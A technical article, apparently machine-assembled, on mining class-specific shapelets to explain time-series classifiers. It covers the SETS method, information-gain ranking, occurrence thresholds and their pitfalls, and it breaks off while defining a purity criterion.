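# Class-specific shapelets as explanations of time-series classifiers

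## Time-series classifiers, shapelets and what is being explained

A class-specific shapelet, or class-shapelet, is a short stretch of a time series whose close matches all occur in series of a single class. Researchers mine a dataset for these patterns and present them as evidence of what a trained classifier has learned about each class. The term comes from *Shapelet-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Multivariate Time Series* (Bahri, Filali Boubrahimi and Hamdi, 2022), which introduces a method called SETS ("shapelet explainer for time series") and tests it on a neural network that forecasts the strength of solar flares.

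### A heartbeat as 96 numbers

A time series is any sequence of values in time order, and time-series classification is the job of sorting such sequences into a fixed set of classes. Heartbeats make a good case. The ECG200 dataset holds 200 electrocardiogram traces, each giving the electrical activity of one beat at 96 successive moments. RDocumentation's *ecg200* puts the count at 133 normal beats and 67 that show myocardial infarction, the medical name for a heart attack. A classifier for this dataset is a function that takes 96 numbers and returns one of the two labels. Its makers fit it to some of the labelled traces and then count how often it gets the others right. (Answering "normal" every time would be right for 66.5% of the whole set, so an accuracy of 70% would be nothing to boast of.)

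*Bake off redux* (Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall, 2023), a large experimental comparison of classifiers, distinguishes univariate series, which have one value at each time point, from multivariate series, which have several, such as temperature and humidity measured together. The values can also be ordered by something other than time. For example, measurements taken in sequence around the outline of a leaf can be processed by the same algorithms as a heartbeat recording.

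The most accurate of these algorithms are hard to follow. ROCKET, the best known of the random-kernel methods, is a good example, even though each of its steps is simple. A kernel is a short list of weights. ROCKET slides it along the series and, at every position, multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products to get a response. The kernel (−1, 0, 1) laid over the values 1, 2, 4 gives 3, and its responses are large wherever the series climbs steeply. ROCKET draws its kernels at random, 10,000 of them by default, with 7, 9 or 11 weights each and gaps of random size between the points they are applied to. For each kernel, it keeps the largest response and the proportion of responses above zero. A linear classifier then assigns a weight to each of the resulting 20,000 numbers.

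One could print all 20,000 coefficients for the heartbeat data, but a cardiologist would learn very little from them, since each belongs to a random filter that carries only a weak signal by itself (O'Rourke, Trisovic and Bertsimas, 2026, *RocketPFN*). Deep networks learn their filters from the data and stack them in layers, which doesn't make them easier to interpret. ResNet and Inception, two standard designs, have roughly 500,000 trainable parameters each by Middlehurst and colleagues' count, and the popular InceptionTime combines five Inception networks.

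These methods remain in use because they are accurate. The field's common benchmark is the UCR archive, a collection of datasets from the University of California, Riverside. On 90 of these datasets, O'Rourke and colleagues list a mean accuracy of 0.882 for both ROCKET and InceptionTime, and 0.900 for HIVE-COTE 2.0, an ensemble of four classifiers that are themselves ensembles. The newest method, their own RocketPFN, also reaches 0.900, on a slightly larger selection of 92. It feeds random-kernel features to a pretrained neural network for tabular data, and both components are opaque.

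Here, a black-box classifier is a trained model *f* that people query for predictions without examining its inner workings. Spinnato, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Any Time Series Classifier with a Subsequence-based Explainer*, attribute the opacity of most current models to their complexity. They also note that ROCKET's usual linear classifier does not return class probabilities, so explanation methods that need them cannot run on it. Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, observe that people can understand a photograph at a glance but rarely a plotted signal. This makes explanations of time-series classifiers harder to judge by eye.

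### Measuring how well a pattern matches

A subsequence is a contiguous stretch of a series. A series of length *m* has *m* − *l* + 1 subsequences of length *l*, which one can picture as the views through a window that slides along one step at a time; a 96-point heartbeat has 77 of length 20. To find out how well a pattern *S* matches a series *T*, one compares *S* with every window *w* of the same length and keeps the smallest distance:

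$$sDist(S,T) = \min_{w \in W} dist(S,w), \qquad dist(S,w) = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{l} (s_j - w_j)^2}$$

Here *W* is the set of all windows of length *l* in *T*, and *dist* is the ordinary Euclidean distance. The result is the matching distance.

Suppose *S* is the small peak (1, 4, 1) and *T* is the series (3, 1, 5, 1). *T* has two windows of length three. The first, (3, 1, 5), is at distance √(2² + 3² + 4²) ≈ 5.39 from *S*. The second, (1, 5, 1), differs from *S* only in the middle value, by 1, so the matching distance is 1.

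Taking the minimum distance discards the position of the best match. A peak at the start of a beat counts the same as one at the end, which is useful when the pattern's position varies but loses information when timing distinguishes the classes. Some methods keep the position. For example, Middlehurst and colleagues describe the Random Dilated Shapelet Transform (RDST), which records the distance, the position of the best match and a measure of how often the pattern recurs.

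Peaks of the same shape can also differ in height, for example because one recording has a stronger signal than another. Shapelet methods therefore commonly z-normalise before comparing, which means subtracting the mean of each stretch from its values and dividing by the standard deviation. In the example, *S* has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so it becomes (−0.71, 1.41, −0.71). The window (1, 5, 1) becomes the same three numbers because it is the same peak, a third taller. The matching distance drops from 1 to 0, while the other window stays 3.35 away. In the terms of *Random Dilated Shapelet Transform* (2021), normalising the pattern and every window independently adds scale invariance to the position invariance that the sliding window already gave.

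Classifiers often use series that are normalised differently. The standard preparation for ROCKET, which O'Rourke and colleagues follow, z-normalises each whole series once. This evens out differences between recordings but preserves the height of a bump relative to the rest of its beat. Window-by-window normalisation removes that relative height as well, so a shapelet search can treat a faint ripple and a tall spike with the same outline as one pattern, even though they are quite different inputs to the classifier.

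### Shapelets as a way to classify

When Ye and Keogh (2009) proposed shapelets in *Time Series Shapelets*, the leading method was the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new series the label of the most similar series in the training data. This classifier has to store and search the entire dataset, and the only explanation for a label is that the new series resembles another one. Ye and Keogh wanted a faster method that would also give some insight into the data.

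Ye and Keogh's opening example is telling the stinging nettle, *Urtica dioica*, from its lookalike *Verbena urticifolia*, whose leaves have nearly the same outline. They turned the outlines into series and found that nearest-neighbour comparison of whole leaves did not do significantly better than guessing, because insect bites and differing stem lengths obscured the small difference between the species. They then searched the subsequences for the one whose distance from its closest match in each leaf best separated the species. It came from the place where the stem joins the leaf, at nearly a right angle in the nettle and at a much shallower angle in *Verbena*. The finished classifier labels a leaf *Verbena* if any stretch of its outline is within a distance of 5.1 of that subsequence, and nettle otherwise.

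A shapelet in this original sense is a subsequence that lies close to *most* series of one class and far from *most* series of the other. A class-shapelet must not match any series outside its own class, but it qualifies even if it matches only a few series within it.

In the same paper, a shapelet led to an explanation in plain words. In a well-known motion-capture dataset, an actor raises and lowers her hand, with a gun in some recordings and without one in others. The shapelet that separated the two was a small dip. Ye and Keogh went back to the video and saw that without a gun, the actor let her hand drop slightly too far before it came back, whereas with a gun she felt carefully for the holster. A decision tree built on this one shapelet classified 93.3% of the test recordings correctly, compared with 91.3% for the nearest-neighbour classifier.

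Such a tree is interpretable by construction, because the rule shown to people is the same rule that makes the decision. The literature calls this ante-hoc or in-hoc interpretability. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied after the model is trained. Some post hoc procedures need access to the internals of one kind of model, while model-agnostic procedures only need to query the model for its outputs.

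If shapelet classifiers were as accurate as black boxes, people could use them and would not need post hoc explanations. Spinnato and colleagues judge that they are far less accurate, particularly on noisy data. In Middlehurst and colleagues' comparison on 112 datasets, however, the shapelet classifier RDST has an average accuracy of 0.876, slightly above ROCKET's 0.868. But RDST draws thousands of shapelets at random and passes three features for each to a linear classifier, so its coefficients are about as hard to interpret as ROCKET's. Shapelet methods in general have closed the accuracy gap, but those that use a single readable rule have hardly narrowed it.

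### Shapelets borrowed to explain other models

A later technique, the shapelet transform, made finding shapelets a separate step from classifying with them. It first collects a set of shapelets, then replaces each series with a list of its matching distances to them, which any ordinary classifier can take as input. Shapelets can therefore be found without building a shapelet classifier afterwards.

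Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Any Time Series Classifier*, use shapelets to explain the decisions of a separate black-box model. For a given series, their method generates artificial ones, some that the black box labels the same way and some that it labels differently, and fits a small shapelet tree to them. The tree shows which stretches a series must contain, and which it must not, to get the black box's label. Spinnato and colleagues generalised this into a system called LASTS, which also outputs example series and a saliency score for each time step, indicating how much that step matters to the prediction. A poster, *Designing Shapelets for Interpretable Data-Agnostic Classification*, takes a similar approach. The black box labels a neighbourhood of synthetic cases, a shapelet classifier is trained to reproduce those labels, and its shapelets serve as the explanation.

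SETS instead takes its shapelets from the labelled training data. Bahri and colleagues ran the shapelet transform on these data, kept the patterns that match in only one class, and used them to build counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a series made to receive a different prediction. SETS first uses the black box when it tests the altered series. Both lines of work continue. *LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations* (2026) cites shapelets as a way to mark the stretches relevant to a prediction and as material for counterfactuals.

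The term "shapelet" originally meant a literal segment of the data closely tied to one class, as Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) recount in *SHAPEX*. In many recent methods, it means a pattern that an optimisation procedure has shaped and that several classes may share. Class-shapelets are shapelets in the original sense.

### One prediction, a whole class, and the data behind both

A local explanation accounts for a single prediction, such as why *f* labelled a particular heartbeat abnormal. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole. A class-level explanation describes that behaviour one class at a time, such as what generally leads *f* to predict "infarction". *L2GTX* (Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues, 2026) describes class-level behaviour as the temporal patterns that a model relies on consistently across cases. According to the paper, most explanation methods for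 time series are local, and most of the few global ones depend on a specific architecture.

A set of correct local explanations may not combine into a correct class-level one. In *CoLaX*, Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026) give the example of a spike in a heartbeat, which may mean one thing in a patient at rest and another during exercise. A local method can treat the two traces separately, but a class-level statement about the spike has to hold for both or include the condition under which it holds.

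A pattern may separate the classes in the data, or the model may rely on it, and these are different properties. A pattern separates the classes when its matches fall in the series of one class and not in those of another. Anyone with the series, the labels and a distance measure can check this without a classifier. A model relies on a pattern when altering that stretch of the series, with the rest held fixed, changes the prediction. Checking this requires querying *f*. How well an explanation reflects what the output depends on is usually called faithfulness.

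ShapeletSim, a small artificial dataset in O'Rourke and colleagues' experiments, shows the two properties. Every series is 500 points of random noise, and those of one class also contain a short triangular pulse at a random position. The pulse separates the classes regardless of the classifier. TabPFN, the pretrained network inside RocketPFN, scores about 0.50, which is chance, when given the 500 raw values as a table row. It scores close to 1.00 when given the features of 1,000 random kernels computed from the same series. A search for class-shapelets in the labelled data would find the same pulse in either case.

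## Extracting candidate subsequences and ranking them

SETS takes its patterns from the shapelet transform. The transform lists every subsequence of every series in a labelled training set as a candidate, computes the matching distance from each candidate to each series, ranks the candidates by how well those distances separate the classes, and removes near-duplicates. The remaining candidates are unaltered segments of the training data, each with a known source series, position and class.

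### How many candidates there are

If a dataset has *n* series of length *m*, and the search allows lengths from *a* to *b*, the number of candidates is

$$N = n\sum_{l=a}^{b}(m-l+1)$$

Bahri and colleagues use 1,354 series, each covering twelve hours in 60 steps, and train on 70% of them, about 948. SETS limits shapelets to half the length of a series, or 30 steps. For each dimension, with a minimum shapelet length of 3, a series has 58 + 57 + … + 31 = 1,246 candidates, so the training set has about 1.18 million. The total is several times larger because each series records several magnetic quantities, each a separate dimension.

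Listing the candidates is quick, but sliding each one along all 948 series takes about 51 billion window comparisons per dimension. The number of candidates and the time needed to compare one candidate with the whole dataset both grow with *n* and with the square of the series length *T*. Their product is the O(*n*²·*T*⁴) that Wang, Emonet and colleagues (2019) quote for the exhaustive search in *Learning Interpretable Shapelets for Time Series Classification through Adversarial Regularization*. Doubling the series length therefore multiplies the work by sixteen. Wang and colleagues tried the original search on ElectricDevices, which has 8,926 training series of only 96 steps, and it had not finished after 48 hours.

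### Scoring a candidate by information gain

To score a candidate, the transform sorts the series by their matching distance and looks for the cut that best separates the classes. Take five series of class A, five of class B, and a candidate from one of the A series:

| Matching distance | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class of the series | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | A | B | B |

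The first distance is zero because the candidate matches itself in the series it came from. One series from class A has a distance of 2.1 because it contains no subsequence very similar to the candidate.

*Applications of shapelet transform to time series classification* (2020), which runs the transform on earthquake, wind and wave data, sets out the standard score. The entropy of a set of series is

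$$H = -p_A\log_2 p_A - p_B\log_2 p_B$$

where *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the shares of the two classes. It measures, in bits, how uncertain one is about the class of a series drawn at random from the set. An even mixture has an entropy of 1 and a set with a single class has an entropy of 0. A cut divides the whole set *D* into a near part and a far part, and its information gain is the entropy it removes:

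$$IG = H(D) - \frac{|D_{near}|}{|D|}H(D_{near}) - \frac{|D_{far}|}{|D|}H(D_{far})$$

In the example, *H*(*D*) is 1. A cut between 0.9 and 1.2 leaves four A series on the near side, with entropy 0, and one A and five B series on the far side, with entropy 0.65. The gain is 1 − 0.4 × 0 − 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.61 bits. Moving the cut one place to the left lowers the gain to 0.40, and moving it one place to the right lowers it to 0.28. No other cut gives a gain above 0.61, so the candidate's score is 0.61.

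The gain depends only on the order of the distances. Candidates of 3 and 30 steps can therefore be ranked together, even though longer stretches tend to lie further apart because they have more points. Every cut between 0.9 and 1.2 also gives the same gain of 0.61, so a separate occurrence threshold determines how small a distance must be to count as a match.

Near-duplicates can fill the top of the ranking, because a good candidate still scores well when shifted by one time step. The usual remedy is to keep the best-scoring version and discard any other candidate that overlaps it in the same series. This does not remove copies from other series. If 300 series of a class share a bump, it can still appear in the ranking 300 times, and the ten best candidates may all show the same pattern.

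### High scores and single-class patterns

Ranking candidates by information gain can place some that are not class-shapelets above some that are. Suppose classes A and B have 50 series each. One candidate lies close to 49 A series and 2 B series. Its gain is about 0.81 bits, but the two B matches mean it is not a class-shapelet. Another candidate lies close to 5 A series and no B series, so it is a class-shapelet, but its gain is only 0.05 bits. A transform that keeps only the top-ranked candidates will probably keep the first and discard the second before anyone has checked which patterns match only one class.

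Information gain also does not depend on which class is closer to the candidate. If the candidate in the table were close to all five B series and far from the other four A series, the near side would hold one A and five B series and the far side four A series. The gain would still be 0.61. The transform labels each candidate with the class of the series it came from, so it would label this one an A pattern although it is typical of B.

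With more than two classes, the plain score favours shared patterns over class-specific ones. The solar-flare data have four classes, based on the strongest flare in the following twelve hours, with class X for the most powerful flares. If the classes are equally large, the entropy starts at 2 bits. A candidate that lies close to all the series of two classes and far from the rest removes 1 bit. A candidate that lies close to every X series and far from the rest removes only 0.81 bits, so it ranks lower.

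The binary shapelet transform reverses this order by merging all classes except the candidate's own into one. The entropy of "X or not X" is 0.81 bits. The pure X pattern removes all of it, whereas the shared pattern removes 0.31. In *A Shapelet Transform for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2017), Bostrom and Bagnall report that their earlier switch to this scoring significantly improved results on problems with many classes. The version in *The Great Time Series Classification Bake Off* (2016) also balances the number of shapelets per class, so one easily recognised class can't fill the whole list.

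Middlehurst and colleagues point out that one-against-the-rest scoring also saves time. With only two groups, the program can easily work out the best score a partly evaluated candidate could still reach. If that score is lower than those already on the list, the program can drop the candidate without computing the remaining distances.

### Searching against the clock

Even with such savings, Bahri and colleagues used a time-limited version of the transform instead of the full search. It draws a candidate at random, scores it, keeps it if it is among the best so far, and repeats until time runs out. They set the limit at four hours for all dimensions together.

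Bostrom and Bagnall provide the evidence for this shortcut. Within a week on a computing cluster, they could enumerate all candidates for 16 of the 22 multivariate datasets in their comparison. Limiting the search to one hour let them process five more, and their best multivariate method was not significantly less accurate under that limit than with full enumeration. They had also tried more sophisticated ways of choosing candidates and found none significantly better than random sampling. The current shapelet transform classifier draws 10,000 candidates by default, and Middlehurst and colleagues note that this does not make it significantly worse on the UCR archive.

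All of this evidence concerns accuracy. A classifier needs only enough patterns to tell the classes apart, with one usable copy of each, and if it misses one pattern, another will often separate the classes just as well. Someone who wants to know which patterns belong to a class needs a fuller list.

The search is likely to miss rare patterns. Drawing 10,000 of the 1.18 million candidates in one dimension means evaluating roughly 0.85% of them. Suppose each series that contains a pattern has five slightly different windows that capture it well. A pattern that occurs in 300 series then offers 1,500 chances to find it, and the probability of missing them all is about three in a million. A pattern that occurs in only 5 series offers 25 chances, and the search misses it about 81% of the time. Repeating the search with a different random seed would find a different selection of these rare patterns.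 A rare pattern's absence from SETS's list is therefore weak evidence that the class lacks it.

SETS also searches each channel separately, so it cannot find a pattern that consists of two channels moving together. Bostrom and Bagnall found that shapelets taken from one channel at a time were significantly less accurate than shapelets cut from all channels at once and slid along the series in step. Single-channel shapelets are easier to plot and describe, which is presumably useful in an explanation.

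### Candidates from landmarks

*ShapeFormer* (Le and Aickelin, 2024) uses the visually prominent points of a series to choose candidates, rather than drawing them at random from all stretches alike. Its discovery algorithm starts by drawing a straight line between the first and last points. The point furthest from this line becomes a landmark and splits the line in two. The algorithm repeats this with the point furthest from its nearest line until the number of landmarks reaches a fifth of the length of the series. Each new landmark adds at most three candidates, each spanning three consecutive landmarks.

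A 60-step series gets 12 landmarks and at most 36 candidates, compared with 1,246 in an exhaustive search. Across their benchmark datasets, Le and Aickelin count about 5,900 candidates on average, compared with 45 million for the classic method. They score the candidates by information gain, using a distance that increases when one subsequence is much more jagged than the other, and keep the same number of top-scoring candidates for each class.

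The savings depend on the assumption that interesting patterns begin and end at prominent points, or landmarks. If a class differs by a faint ripple on a flat stretch, there may be no landmark there to produce a candidate. Le and Aickelin found that average accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.864 as they increased the number of landmarks from a twentieth to a fifth of the series length, then stayed level as they added more. But half of their classifier applies ordinary convolution filters to the series, which could make up for patterns that the discovery step missed.

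Le and Aickelin call a shapelet class-specific if it comes from a series of its class and lies much nearer to that class than to the others. This is a weaker condition than occurring only in that class. ShapeFormer uses the extracted subsequences only as starting values and adjusts them during training, so the final shapelets may no longer match anything in the data. Huang and colleagues got worse explanations with ShapeFormer's shapelets than with their own. For someone who wants readable patterns, the discovery algorithm is useful without the training that follows it.

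### Patterns learned by gradient descent

A 2014 method called Learning Shapelets learns shapelets by optimisation instead of extracting them from the series. It starts from rough guesses at the shapelets, computes their matching distances to each series, and feeds the distances to a logistic regression. Gradient descent then adjusts the regression weights and the shapelets' values together to improve the predictions. This takes far less computation than an exhaustive search. Wang and colleagues' implementation took 71 minutes on ElectricDevices, the dataset on which the original search ran out of time. *Time-series Shapelets with Learnable Lengths* (2023) extends the idea by also learning the shapelets' lengths.

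This procedure does not reward a shapelet for resembling the data. Suppose the series are not normalised, and every series in class A is constant at 1 and every series in class B is constant at 2. A constant shapelet at 10 is 9 units from A and 8 units from B at each time step, so its distances separate the classes perfectly, even though no series has values near 10. The shapelet also does not clearly belong to either class, because it is slightly closer to B but occurs in neither.

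Wang and colleagues aim to make learned shapelets resemble real stretches of the training series. Their classifier is a small convolutional network whose filters serve as the shapelets. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these filters from real stretches. Each round of training improves the classifier, improves the discriminator, and alters the filters so that the discriminator classifies them as real. On the Wine dataset, they show a filter that resembles nothing in the data after 20 rounds but closely follows a real series after 8,000.

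Over 85 datasets, the average accuracy is 0.76, compared with 0.77 for Learning Shapelets. Wang and colleagues regard this as a small loss. But the same network without the discriminator reaches 0.80, so four percentage points is a fairer estimate of the accuracy lost by making the shapes realistic. The loss varies a lot between datasets, and on the ECG200 heartbeats the discriminator raised accuracy from 0.89 to 0.92.

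The discriminator's real examples come from the whole training set, regardless of class, so it pushes each filter to look like a stretch of some series but doesn't tie the filter to a class. The network also measures a match by multiplying and adding, as ROCKET does, so a filter that looks like a heartbeat segment can respond more strongly to a tall stretch with a somewhat different outline than to a small one with exactly the right shape.

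Kotera, Mumao and Fukui (2019), in *Learning subsequences considering class correspondence based on time series data classification*, address the missing tie to a class. They train a separate copy of Learning Shapelets for each class *c*, which only has to distinguish *c* from everything else, and they add a term to its loss:

$$F_c = L(Y_c,\hat{Y}_c) + \lambda_w\lVert W_c\rVert_1 + \lambda_c\sum_{i}\sum_{k} Y_{i,c}\,M_{c,i,k}$$

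The first term is the standard classification loss. The second pushes most of the regression weights *W*<sub>c</sub> to zero, so that only a few shapelets affect the prediction. In the third, *M*<sub>c,i,k</sub> is the matching distance from the class's *k*-th shapelet to series *i*, and *Y*<sub>i,c</sub> is 1 if that series belongs to the class and 0 otherwise. The sum grows as a shapelet gets farther from the series of its own class, which rules out solutions like the flat line at height 10. After this stage the shapelets stay fixed, and a final logistic regression uses them all to predict the class.

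On Coffee, a dataset of spectra from robusta and arabica beans, the five largest weights in the final regression are 1.108, 0.768 and three zeros. The classifier therefore depends on two shapelets, one per class, and each closely follows the curves of its class. With ordinary Learning Shapelets, the five largest weights range from 0.366 to 0.158, and many of the shapelets have no visible relation to the data. On the motion-capture recordings with and without a gun, the method recovered the dip that Ye and Keogh had found by search and assigned it to the class without a gun.

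Kotera and colleagues' method loses between zero and seven percentage points of accuracy on the six datasets they tried. (The four-point loss on Coffee is a single mistake, because the test set has only 28 series.) The method restores each shapelet's association with a class. However, the added term only pulls a shapelet towards its own class and doesn't push it away from the others, so it can still match series from other classes. The resulting shapelet is also roughly an average of similar subsequences, so it may summarise them well without being identical to any of them.

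### Extraction methods from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work still extracts candidates directly from the series. *ShapeCond* (2026), a method for condensing a large dataset into a small one, prunes the candidates and scores the rest by information gain. It compares each candidate only with windows near the candidate's original position, so the time this takes no longer depends on the length of the series. ShapeFormer limits its matching in the same way after finding its shapelets.

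The resulting patterns are as easy to plot as before, but each now represents a shape that appears at about a particular time rather than anywhere in the series. This suits heartbeats, which are usually aligned, but would fail on ShapeletSim, where the pulse can appear anywhere. Dilation, which *Random Dilated Shapelet Transform* adopted from convolution methods, also changes what a shapelet represents. It compares values several steps apart, so a dilated shapelet is a set of spaced-out points, and a person has to imagine the curve through them.

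*DE3S* (2025), a method for classifying medical series early, cuts series into patches and learns "soft-sparse" shape features from them instead of using fixed excerpts. A reader can locate a patch in its own series, but has no template to compare with another patient's recording. SoftShape (2025) divides the segments of a series into important and unimportant ones. Lee, Lee and Lee (2026) object in *INSHAPE* that the unimportant segments still contribute to the prediction, which makes it unclear which patterns produced it.

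Lee and colleagues also measured how well a shapelet classifier's few best shapelets represent the whole model. SBM, another 2025 method, learns its shapelets by gradient descent and passes the distances to a linear model. On the 128 UCR datasets, its average accuracy is 0.74 with all its shapelets and 0.42 with only the three with the largest weights. Laid over a series, the full set covers 98% of it, and the shapelets overlap almost everywhere. Showing only three shapelets, even well-chosen ones, therefore hides how much of the series the model uses.

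INSHAPE chooses patterns separately for each series. A standard algorithm first splits the series at points where its behaviour changes. One network then selects which segments to keep and sets the rest to zero, and a second network classifies the result. On the UCR datasets, INSHAPE keeps an average of 2.4 segments per series, covering about half the length, and reaches an average accuracy of 0.84, the highest in the INSHAPE paper's comparison of shapelet methods. The segments are real data in their original positions, and they never overlap. Because the zeros also keep their positions, some of the information about the class may lie in where the kept segments are rather than in their shape.

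To move from single series to whole classes, Lee and colleagues cluster the kept segments and take the centre of each cluster as a general pattern. Replacing every segment with its nearest general pattern lowers the average accuracy on 18 datasets from 0.87 to 0.81. They then count how often each pattern occurs in each class. For ECG5000, another heartbeat dataset, they plot the five most frequent patterns. All five are shared between classes, so none would be a class-shapelet by the strict definition. Two of the classes share a pattern early in the beat and differ mainly in which of two other patterns occurs more often later on.

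## Locating occurrences and keeping the patterns of one class

The shapelet transform gives SETS a ranked list of shapelets and the distance from each one to every training series. Because every shapelet has some distance to every series, SETS needs an occurrence threshold to find the shapelets that belong to one class. This threshold is the largest distance that counts as a match.

### From distances to class-shapelets

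Bahri and colleagues modified the transform to record the distance and position of every potential match, not only the smallest distance in each series. SETS then does the following for each shapelet:

1. It keeps the windows that lie within the threshold. These are the shapelet's occurrences.
2. It looks up the classes of the series that contain them.
3. If it finds more than one class, it discards the shapelet. If it finds only one, the shapelet is a class-shapelet.
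4. It averages the positions of a class-shapelet's occurrences. Bahri and colleagues call the result the occurrence distribution, and SETS later uses it to decide where to insert the pattern into another series.

Every shapelet matches the series it comes from at distance zero, so a class-shapelet can only belong to the class of that series. The filter therefore discards a candidate that comes from a series of class A but is typical of class B, however highly it ranked.

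The result can depend on the threshold. In the earlier ten-series example of information gain, four of the five A series are at distances 0.0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 from the candidate, and the nearest B series is at 1.2.

| Threshold | A series that match | B series that match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2 | 0 | kept |
| 1.0 | 4 | 0 | kept |
| 1.3 | 4 | 1 | discarded |

The shapelet passes at any threshold below 1.2. Lowering the threshold can only remove matches, so a shapelet that passes at one threshold also passes at every lower one. At thresholds close to zero, each shapelet matches little besides its own source, so almost every shapelet passes. Exclusivity is therefore easy to obtain and means little without the coverage. This shapelet alone covers 80% of class A at a threshold of 1.0, but only 40% at 0.45.

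### How implementations set the threshold

The SETS paper calls the threshold "predefined" and gives no value, which is common. For example, the *Shapelets* documentation for tslearn, a Python library for time series, counts a shapelet as present when the distance is "small enough".

The Python package tscf_eval includes a maintained implementation of SETS. By default, it sets each shapelet's threshold at the 10th percentile of that shapelet's matching distances to all the training series, so each shapelet matches about a tenth of the series.

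The solar-flare data has roughly 948 training series, so every shapelet would match about 95 of them. If a pattern occurs in only 5 series, all of class X, the threshold would also count the 90 next-closest series as matches, and the filter would discard the pattern unless those were all class X too. A pattern that occurs in all of the roughly 212 class X training series could pass the filter, but SETS would find it in only about 95 of them and calculate its coverage as 45%.

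A class with fewer than a tenth of the series can't have any class-shapelets at this setting. Libras, a dataset of hand movements from Brazilian sign language, has 180 training series in 15 classes, or 12 per class on average. Each shapelet would match 18 series, so a class of 12 can't contain all the matches. In the ten-series example, by contrast, the 10th percentile is 0.36, so the shapelet matches only its own source and passes automatically.

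When no shapelet survives, tscf_eval prints a warning that suggests sampling more candidates or raising the percentile. Raising the percentile can only make survival less likely, because it adds matches, and any of these may be in a second class. It is better to lower the percentile and then check how many series each surviving shapelet matches, in case it is very few.

The German research centre FZI includes SETS in its explanation library TSInterpret. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of TSInterpret*, this version is based on Omar Bahri's original code. FZI's *SETS* documentation lists a default of 0.1 for the threshold parameter but doesn't explain its unit. Users can try other values without repeating the shapelet search, and they can also switch off the single-class filter.

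An absolute threshold would let the number of matches vary with the pattern, but it has to allow for length, since longer stretches tend to lie further apart. The distance in tscf_eval already does this. It z-normalises the shapelet and the window, adds up the squared differences and divides by the length *l*. The result depends only on the correlation *r* between the two:

$$d = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l}(\bar{s}_j - \bar{w}_j)^2 = 2(1-r)$$

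Here *s̄* and *w̄* are the normalised shapelet and window. A threshold of 0.1 on this scale requires a correlation of at least 0.95, whatever the length. With a percentile threshold, the required correlation might be 0.98 for one shapelet and 0.6 for another, and a plot of the two shapelets would not show the difference.

### Flat stretches that match a peak

Z-normalisation stretches every window to the same height, including windows that contain only measurement noise. This is mainly a problem for short shapelets. If three consecutive values are independent noise, there is about a 10% chance that they correlate at 0.95 or more with the small peak (1, 4, 1). A 60-step series has 58 windows of length three, so a series of pure noise contains about six matches on average, even if the noise is a thousandth as tall as the original peak.

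If a short shapelet matches noise in every class, the filter discards it. But if only one class has quiet stretches, and strong trends mask the noise in the others, the filter may keep a "peak" that is just sensor noise. Longer shapelets rarely match random noise, but a long, steep rise can match a tiny, steady drift.

Normalising a perfectly flat window would mean dividing by its standard deviation, which is zero, so tscf_eval replaces the window with zeros. Its distance from any shapelet is then exactly 1, the same as for a window whose correlation with the shapelet is 0.5. A flat window therefore counts as a better match for a peak than a bump whose correlation with that peak is 0.4, and it counts as an occurrence whenever the threshold is 1 or more.

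Requiring a minimum standard deviation before normalising would exclude both kinds of false match, but the user would have to choose the minimum, which determines how faint a pattern can be and still count. RDST, the method in *Random Dilated Shapelet Transform*, by default normalises a random 80% of its shapelets and compares the rest without normalising, on the grounds that one can't tell whether scale matters without prior knowledge. This suits a classifier, which can give more weight to whichever comparison works better. In an explanation, each plotted pattern would need a label showing which comparison produced its matches.

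### Overlapping matches and average positions

A shapelet that fits well at one position usually also fits fairly well one step to either side. Suppose the windows starting at steps 10 to 14 have distances 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.1. At a threshold of 1.0, four windows match, although the pattern occurs only once.

In *Shapelet-based Temporal Association Rule Mining for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, Bahri, Li and colleagues (2022) treat such windows as a single occurrence and keep only the closest match, which here starts at step 12. This can merge two real bumps if they are closer together than the length of the shapelet, but it prevents most double counting. tscf_eval instead records every matching window. This does not affect the single-class filter, which depends only on which series contain a match, but it distorts the record of positions, because a series with four overlapping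 matches counts four times as much as a series with one.

Different shapelets can also overlap. Lee and colleagues looked at the top one to three shapelets of several existing methods and found overlaps of 13–44% on the UCR datasets. The same rule-mining paper clusters similar shapelets before plotting them, which makes the plots easier to read but may reduce accuracy if the classifier also uses the clusters.

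A more basic problem is that the average position can be one where the pattern never occurs. If a pattern starts at step 5 in half of the series and at step 45 in the other half, SETS would insert it at step 25. A classifier that is sensitive to timing might not respond to the pattern there, even if it relies on the same pattern at step 5.

The code in tscf_eval places the shapelet midway between the first and last time steps covered by any occurrence, instead of using an average. It finds these steps from a "heat map" that counts how many occurrences cover each time step. According to a comment in the code, this matches the original implementation. The midpoint can be even less representative than the average. For example, if a 10-step shapelet has 19 occurrences starting at step 4 and one starting at step 40, the average start is 5.8, but the midpoint rule starts the shapelet at step 21.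 Using the highest point of the same heat map would have given step 4.

### One wrong label, and the alternative of a minimum purity

Under the strict rule, a single match in a series from another class disqualifies a shapelet, even if that series is mislabelled. Suppose 2% of labels are wrong, independently of each other, and a pattern truly occurs in one class only. If it occurs in 5 series, the chance that all 5 are labelled correctly is about 90%. If it occurs in 95, the chance is about 15%. The rule is therefore most likely to discard the patterns that are most typical of a class.

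Correct labels can cause the same problem near the boundary between classes. Solar-flare classes divide a continuous scale of strength, so a region that later produces a flare just below the threshold for class X is labeled M. Its magnetic readings may be almost the same as those of a region that produces a slightly stronger flare. If both sets of readings contain the same pattern, the filter discards it for both classes.

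The usual remedy is to require a minimum purity, which is the share of matching series that belong to the target class *c*:

$$purity(S) = \frac{\text{series of class } c \text{ that match } S}{\text{all series that match } S}$$

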